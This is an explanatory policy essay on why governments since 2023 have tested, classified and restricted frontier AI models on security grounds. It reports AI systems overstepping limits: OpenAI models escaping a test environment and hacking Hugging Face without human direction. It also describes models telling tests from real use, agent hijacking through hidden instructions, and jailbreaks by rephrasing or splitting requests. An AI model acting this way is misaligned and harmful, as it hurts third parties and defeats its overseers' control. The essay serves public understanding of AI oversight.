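# Why governments treat AI models as potentially dangerous, whether or not the models are intelligent

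## What does it mean for a government to treat an AI model as dangerous?

Since 2023, several governments have begun to test individual artificial intelligence (AI) models for their usefulness to hackers and weapon makers, sort models into official categories by what they can do, and in a few cases limit who may use them. An AI model is a computer program that has learned its tasks from large amounts of data, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions written by a programmer. Most rules about software apply to a particular use, such as lending or medical diagnosis, but the newer measures apply to the model itself, sometimes before any customer has used it. Officials justify these measures on grounds of national security.

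The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write computer code, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer. The newest models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families are frontier models today. The leading models of 2023 no longer qualify, because newer ones are more capable. Few organisations can build a frontier model because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

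### Weights, safeguards and who holds the model

Today's models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The resulting numbers are called weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run it.

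A model that can write useful code can also write harmful code, so developers add safeguards. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it further to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that check what the user asks and what the model answers, and monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past all these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that jailbreaks have become harder to find but still succeed at a high rate, sometimes just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

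How well safeguards work depends on where the model runs. Most frontier models run only on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface without ever seeing the weights. After release, the company can still close an account, repair a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. The download doesn't include the filters on the company's servers, and a user can undo the built-in refusals by retraining the model on harmful examples. The developer also can't take the model back. Websites that host shared models can delete their copies, which will put off casual users, but a determined person will find another copy.

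Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and people without a frontier company's budget can adapt the model to a neglected language. For this reason, some policy analysts prefer to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each adds an acceptable amount.

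If a model runs on company servers, officials have one company to deal with. Once a developer has published the weights, officials have nobody to instruct, so any effective measure has to come before release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that worries officials in a hosted model may be free to download soon afterwards.

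### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately does harm with a model's help. Officials worry most about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons. They want to know the uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues describe a cybersecurity competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same findings could help a defender repair the software or an intruder break into it, and criminal and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Evidence about weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological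 weapon. Nobody had shown a novice doing so, and it is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials holds people back.

Theft or spread means that a model reaches an adversary or someone else the state did not want to have it. Theft matters mainly because it permits misuse. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any that is free to download, and would have no reputation or business to lose. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, although research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The United States' action against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 may have been a response to spread. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports a claim that Anthropic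 prompted the action by sharing powerful versions of a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. He treats this as one of several rival explanations and doubts that anyone will find out which is right. If this one is right, the worry about spread extends even to a company in an allied country that got the model from its maker.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. No one needs to intend the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment during a test of their capabilities, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). OpenAI said the models targeted Hugging Face because it was a potential source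 of models and data sets needed to complete the test.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues use it only for cases in which a system is outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for that. The July incident doesn't meet their definition, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and the two companies investigated it together. But it casts some doubt on the February judgement, because the models escaped and carried out the intrusion without human direction.

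### Official acts, from weakest to strongest

Here, a government's posture means the stance it shows through its official acts rather than its leaders' statements. Those acts vary greatly in how much they commit the state to, and they can be roughly ranked on that basis.

A public warning is the weakest sign that a government treats AI models as dangerous. On 16 October 2025, the annual threat update from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included loss of control of AI as a potential future threat, according to the House of Lords Library. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. AI might never "mean" us harm, he said, but he called it "reckless" to disregard the harm it could do, as Holden reported for Reuters. The speech is good evidence of what a senior official was worried about, but it is not a shift in posture, because it required no company to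 change a product and no agency to spend money. Another official could have taken the opposite line a week later without consequence.

Government testing requires more of both sides, because the state has to hire people who can probe a model for dangerous capabilities and the company has to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In August 2026 the White House settled a further framework for testing models'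 hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, so a company that takes part still decides whether to release its model.

A state may next create a legal or classified category for models it considers to need special handling. In the US, the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) defines a "covered frontier model" by a threshold of cyber capability that the National Security Agency sets in secret. A category may have little effect at first, but it matters because later rules can refer to it and because someone in government now has the ongoing job of deciding which models belong in it.

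A condition on release goes further, because it changes what a company does with a finished product. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that, by mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

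The strongest step a government can take is to restrict access, either by barring a class of people from a model or by taking it away from people who already have it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days after Anthropic released them, and the company had to shut them down, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The department used export control, which requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The order still allowed US citizens to use the models, but Froman explains that a company can hardly sort the users of a widely distributed product by nationality at short notice, so the order worked as a blanket ban. It could work only because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and it would not have affected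 copies that people had already downloaded.

Categories, conditions and restrictions count as treating a model as dangerous, because they either give a public body a lasting duty or change who can use the model. Testing is a borderline case. It counts when officials get access before release to look for harmful capabilities, because a state does not normally ask to examine a private company's unfinished product unless it thinks the product might be a security problem. Testing a model to decide whether to buy it would not count.

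This ordering is rough for two reasons. First, a "request" from a government that can ban the product may leave a company little choice, so official labels can understate the pressure on it. The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, yet *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that grew out of it as de facto licensing. Second, stronger measures don't necessarily last longer. A drastic restriction can be a one-off, and formal acts can be reversed. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI safety, issued in October 2023, on 20 January 2025.

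A government may also badly want the technology it treats as dangerous. The Congressional Research Service compares the American approach to AI models with the handling of dual-use technologies such as lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Three days after he signed the order on covered models, the president issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their own staff. A government that treats a model as dangerous is therefore claiming a say in who gets it and on what terms.

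### Intelligence, capability and the decision to act

Arguments about AI policy often run together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

One question is whether a model is intelligent: whether it understands what it produces, and whether it reasons or only appears to. People disagree about the answer, about what evidence would settle it, and about what words like "intelligent" and "understand" mean.

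Another question is whether a model has a given harmful capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A capability is what a model can be shown to do on a task, whatever goes on inside it. Bengio and colleagues define the term to cover both humans and AI systems, and their definition does not mention inner workings. Evaluators test for a capability by setting the task and scoring the result. They have to test each capability separately because the abilities of current models are uneven. Systems that reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad could still fail to count the objects in a picture, so a model that fails at counting may still be able to hack a network. However, results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

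Whether the state should act is a policy question, and two governments that accept the same test result could reasonably answer it differently. The decision depends on the model's capability, how likely somebody is to misuse it, how bad the result would be, how much the model adds to what that person could already do, what defenders and researchers would lose without it, and whether the available measure would work. Timing also matters, because officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma."

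Confusing whether a model is intelligent with what it can do, or with how governments should treat it, leads to bad inferences. Someone who argues that a model needs no oversight because it only predicts the next word has ignored what the model can do. It is also a mistake to take a government ban as a sign that the model can think, since the ban may be a response to the model's capabilities.

The central claim about the conduct of governments since 2023 is that they decide whether to act by asking what a model can do, and leave open whether it is intelligent. The claim is about officials' reasons, so it could be true even if they act unwisely. It would be false if officials had restricted a model because they believed it had a mind, and it would need heavy qualification if they had restricted one for reasons largely unrelated to its capabilities. Some observers suspect that the June ban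 was such a case. Froman also records their account, in which the ban was one more step in a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic over the limits the company had tried to put on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

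## How did AI models enter security policy between 2023 and 2025?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. China and the United States both agreed to the summit's statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, either from deliberate misuse or from developers' failure to control them. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they considered the matter urgent partly because nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made their capabilities hard to predict.

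The declaration defined "frontier" models as those whose capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models of the day, and it contained nothing about whether a model thinks. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to work on safety testing, but each country remained free to classify risks as it chose. The declaration was a joint public warning and did not require companies to change anything.

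### The first duty to report

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which would place firmer obligations on American developers. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through a power that Congress has granted. The law firm Covington explained in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that Biden based the developers' obligations mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president speed up and expand supplies for national defence.

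The reporting duties applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order called "dual-use foundation models". Officials would at first identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the companies to tell the government what training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

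Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to get biological weapons, or could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The 2023 requirement also covered tests of whether a model could influence real or virtual events, and whether it might copy or spread itself, which is a loss-of-control concern.

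Another provision relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden invoked an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

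None of these provisions let an official stop a training run or a release. A company whose model did alarmingly well at designing a pathogen had to report the result and any steps it had taken in response. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that concern about broader social harms, such as discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs, drove the order as a whole. But the administration used a national defence law to compel the makers of the largest models to act.

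### Testing by subject

The government also needed people who could run such tests. In the week of the Bletchley summit, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The 2023 order had called for a National Security Memorandum on AI, as the think tank CSIS notes in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and Biden issued it on 24 October 2024. In it, the White House (2024) divided model testing among agencies by type of harm.

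| Agency | Risk | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous behaviour | Voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| National Security Agency | Offensive cyber operations | Ability to run fast classified tests | 120 days |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological | Ability to run classified and unclassified tests | 120 days |
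| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Chemical and biological | Plan for future classified tests | 210 days |

The split exists because a tester who wants to find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know what a correct answer looks like, which is secret. The Energy Department was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more dangerous abilities, since a thief or the user of an open-weight model could also train the model further. Those planning the chemical and biological tests also had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking them for weapons development.

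If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to send the finding and any advice to the developer. The memorandum gave no power to block the release, and companies took part in the institute's tests voluntarily. The memorandum also separated these tests from those agencies run on products they are considering buying, so the institute could test models the government had no plans to use.

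### Weights under export control

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced the AI Diffusion rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Most of the rule covered the chips that companies use to train and run models. But it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The bureau said it feared that better models would help malicious actors make chemical or biological weapons, mount cyber operations and carry out mass surveillance.

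The controls applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would need a licence to send them abroad, and officials would refuse by default, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies based in the United States or in one of 18 favoured places, including Japan, Britain and South Korea, could generally export the weights without a licence unless the destination was under an American arms embargo, as China is. Those companies were also the only ones that could store the weights outside the favoured group, and they had to use data centres that met strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

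The controls exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Licensing can't stop published weights from spreading, and there is little point in restricting a closed model when a better one is freely available. But the exemption meant that developers of open models partly determined which closed models were controlled. Whenever they released a stronger model, some closed models would have become exempt, even if they were still as useful to an attacker.

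### The apparent retreat

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump repealed Order 14110, ending the developers' duty to report under it. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, as the law firm McDermott recounts in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said too much restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". About 60 countries signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

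The American refusal fits Vance's speech, although he also promised in it to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. A British government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. The British refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a loss of interest in AI's dangers, although people often cite both refusals as signs of retreat.

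Next, on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier, but it did not argue that the weights of powerful models were harmless. On the same day, it warned about the use of American chips to train Chinese models and promised a replacement rule.

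The withdrawal was also incomplete. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found a year later that the department had never taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. As of 12 May 2026, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The office also concluded that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the regulation even though nobody was enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

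On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for much too long, but he gave the renamed body mostly security work. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and would look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

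Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie saw the old institute's core mission continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*). A comparison with the 2024 memorandum partly supports both views. Both the old and new remits cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and make the institute industry's main point of contact for testing. However, the memorandum also asked testers to consider privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate, and it named autonomous behaviour as a risk to assess, none of which appeared among Lutnick's examples.

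### What the Action Plan added

In July 2025, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which commits the government to being "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It puts CAISI in charge of testing for these risks together with developers. The plan argues that because American models are ahead, any dangerous capabilities they have today are ones that adversaries will soon have too.

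This suggests that the government still thought of models as dangerous. It is also an argument for testing that opponents of regulation can accept, because the purpose is to learn what is coming, and it doesn't assume that American companies are the problem.

Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* highlights the plan's suggestion that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A poor test result could then have legal consequences without any new statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's support for better evaluations but noted that the science of measuring AI capabilities was still at an early stage. The plan did not require developers to submit models for testing. It also directed much of CAISI's attention abroad, instructing it to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

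### CAISI tests DeepSeek

In a letter of 1 August 2025, senators also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1 and to find out whether the models were sending American data to the Chinese military (Office of Senator Young, 2025).

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers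 ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines instead of using the company's online service.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. The testers also found that a cheaper American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar work. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

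The gap in security was much wider. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as hiding instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent does something its user never wanted. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

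Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result partly supports this, since a company that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email is taking a risk it could reduce by choosing another model. The size of the risk is less clear, because "12 times more likely" could describe a rise from rare to occasional or from occasional to routine. The weakness is also not a fixed feature of Chinese models. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

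The 94% jailbreak figure is less relevant to what a determined criminal could do than to casual misuse and to businesses that build products on DeepSeek's model and expect it to refuse harmful requests. The weights of DeepSeek and gpt-oss are both public, so a criminal with some skill can remove the refusals from either model without a jailbreak.

The evaluation did not support the senators' worry about backdoors. The model developer Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the government had turned open science into a security scare, and noted that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He is right to separate these from a tendency to obey bad instructions, which is a defect but not necessarily deliberate. The tests could not have shown whether data was going to China, because CAISI ran copies on its own machines, whereas data typed into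 DeepSeek's own app goes to the company.

The evaluation therefore combined at least two kinds of danger. A model can be dangerous because it is good at something harmful, or because it is badly defended and exposes the people who rely on it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than the American ones and much more poorly defended. It also reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a concern about influence that has little to do with capability. An official who wanted to know whether R1 could help somebody break into a power station would have learned most from the benchmark scores and almost nothing from the findings on narratives.

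Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were scoring higher on hacking tests. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition exercises. DeepSeek's R1, released in January, had scored 26.7% and 16.7%, so the best score for a Chinese open-weight model had roughly doubled on both tests in ten months. CAISI stressed that Kimi was only a modest advance on DeepSeek's V3.1, which had also scored 40% on Cybench, and that GPT-5 was still far ahead on that test at 73.5%. The lag behind American models matters for competition between countries, but the risk to a hospital with old software depends on how capable the available models are, even if better ones exist.

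### Did policy move from "safety" to "security"?

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift from AI safety under Executive Order 14110 to AI security. It gave aligning AI with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security.

Official vocabulary changed more sharply than officials' concerns did. The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, after Britain had made a similar change to its own institute in February 2025. The binding part of Biden's Order 14110 was already about biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights. Values and rights were prominent elsewhere in Biden's policy, but his administration never gave them the same legal force for frontier models.

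The definition of security is also too narrow for what the agencies were doing. The rules on guarding weights were meant to protect models from hackers, but most of the testing in the 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan was meant to protect other people from someone using the model. Those tests would be the same whether they were called safety or security tests.

The sharper change in 2025 was from mandatory to voluntary oversight. In mid-January, developers were legally required to report on their largest models, and exporting the most advanced closed weights was about to require a licence. By the end of May, the reporting requirement was gone and Commerce had told its staff to ignore the licensing rule, leaving only voluntary testing. In that respect the government did retreat, although officials still described the same dangers and CAISI still measured them.

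This may be why people disagreed so much about Order 14409, the June 2026 order on covered frontier models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, while the Congressional Research Service thought it broadly continued the existing reliance on voluntary tests and partnerships. Cameron's reading fits better if the order is compared with the speeches of early 2025, and the research service's if it is compared with CAISI's work since then. Neither the speeches nor the testing had changed the government's underlying power over exports. The Diffusion rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which a president could not repeal, and when Commerce dropped the rule, it did not dispute that the act could cover a model's weights.

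## What evidence alarmed officials in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public. The company had spent the previous few weeks using the model to search for flaws in software that people already depended on. Anthropic reported that it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-days are flaws that the software's developers do not know about, and attackers prize them because nobody has written a fix yet.

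An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't, and often has to combine several exploits to gain useful access. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and then assemble the parts into a complete one. They give this ability as one of the main reasons for withholding the model from general release.

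Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, with roughly 50 organisations getting access to Mythos to scan their own code. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic's security researchers said that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. Withholding such details is standard practice in computer security, but it meant governments had to rely largely on a company's account of its own product. The later figure of 10,000 flaws is better evidence, because the partners were examining code they knew, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker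 could have used.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, people disagreed about how significant Mythos was, but governments thought they needed independent verification. Britain was well placed to provide it because AISI had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists the chair of the Financial Stability Board and the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official among those who voiced concern about frontier AI and hacking. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries. Banks have a stake because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so one flaw can expose many of them at once.

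In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

### How AISI tests a model's hacking ability

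AISI's simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports 95 challenges, on subjects such as cryptography and attacks on websites. They range from beginner to expert level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos completed 73% of them.

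Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in the right order across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks laid out like a real organisation's. The evaluators give the model a goal and access to the network, and it then works without human help.

AISI's main result in April came from a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

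AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still making progress as it approached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. The score therefore depends partly on how much the tester spends, and a well-funded attacker might spend more.

Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding from this that power stations were safe from Mythos, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

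The Last Ones also left out obstacles that a real attacker might face. The network had no staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The test did not penalise Mythos for actions that would have set off an alarm, and it gave the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access, but could not say for sure how the model would perform against good defences. Many hospitals, councils and small firms have weakly defended systems, so even this limited finding gave officials reason to worry.

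### A second model within weeks

By early May, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4% of the expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The institute considered the difference within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the gap between this Mythos score and the 73% AISI reported for the model in April. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult challenge in under 11 minutes for $1.73. Older models were well behind, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%, according to gentic.news.

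GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news and three according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Whichever figure is right, ten attempts are too few to distinguish its success rate from that of the first version of Mythos.

The sceptics' favourite evidence became the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, records their point that the two models were level on a range of hacking tests. If a rival could launch an equally capable model, they reasoned, perhaps Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of its own.

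The tie weakens the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it gives officials little comfort because it means two companies had reached the same level within weeks of each other. It also limits what Anthropic could achieve by restricting access to its own model. According to gentic.news, AISI warned that hacking ability was emerging from general improvements in AI. If so, any company that builds a better general-purpose model should expect it to be better at hacking too.

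In mid-May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic had given this version to its partners. It was twice as likely to finish The Last Ones, AISI's main test, as the version AISI had described to the public a month earlier under the same name. At least one model could now solve each of AISI's ranges.

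### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the National Security Agency had reported that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. The agency is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, so if the claim is literally true, the model could defeat some of the best defences anywhere, which would go far beyond what AISI had found.

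However, the claim is hard to interpret because it reached the public second-hand, with only a result and a rough time. It doesn't specify where the model started, what counted as breaking in, whether anyone was trying to stop the model, or how much the agency's own experts helped it.

The significance of the result depends mostly on where the model started. Governments normally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so the agency presumably had to connect the model to them or place it inside. Security teams often begin exercises with this kind of access because they assume an intruder will eventually get in. Such a test can reveal serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a criminal with a Mythos account could reach the same systems from outside. "Broke into" could also mean anything from reading one protected file to controlling a whole network.

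A sceptic can accept that the agency ran a test and was shaken by the result, but still doubt that the result means what it seems to. Warner's statement is good evidence of what senior lawmakers were hearing in the month the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. It is much weaker evidence of the model's abilities than AISI's three successes in ten, because AISI published its test conditions.

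### The Hugging Face incident

The earlier evidence was about what a person could do with a model's help. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that it said an autonomous AI system had driven "end to end". Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models users download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the case a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

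Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring the upper limit of its models' hacking ability, so it had made them less likely to refuse and run them without its usual filters. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

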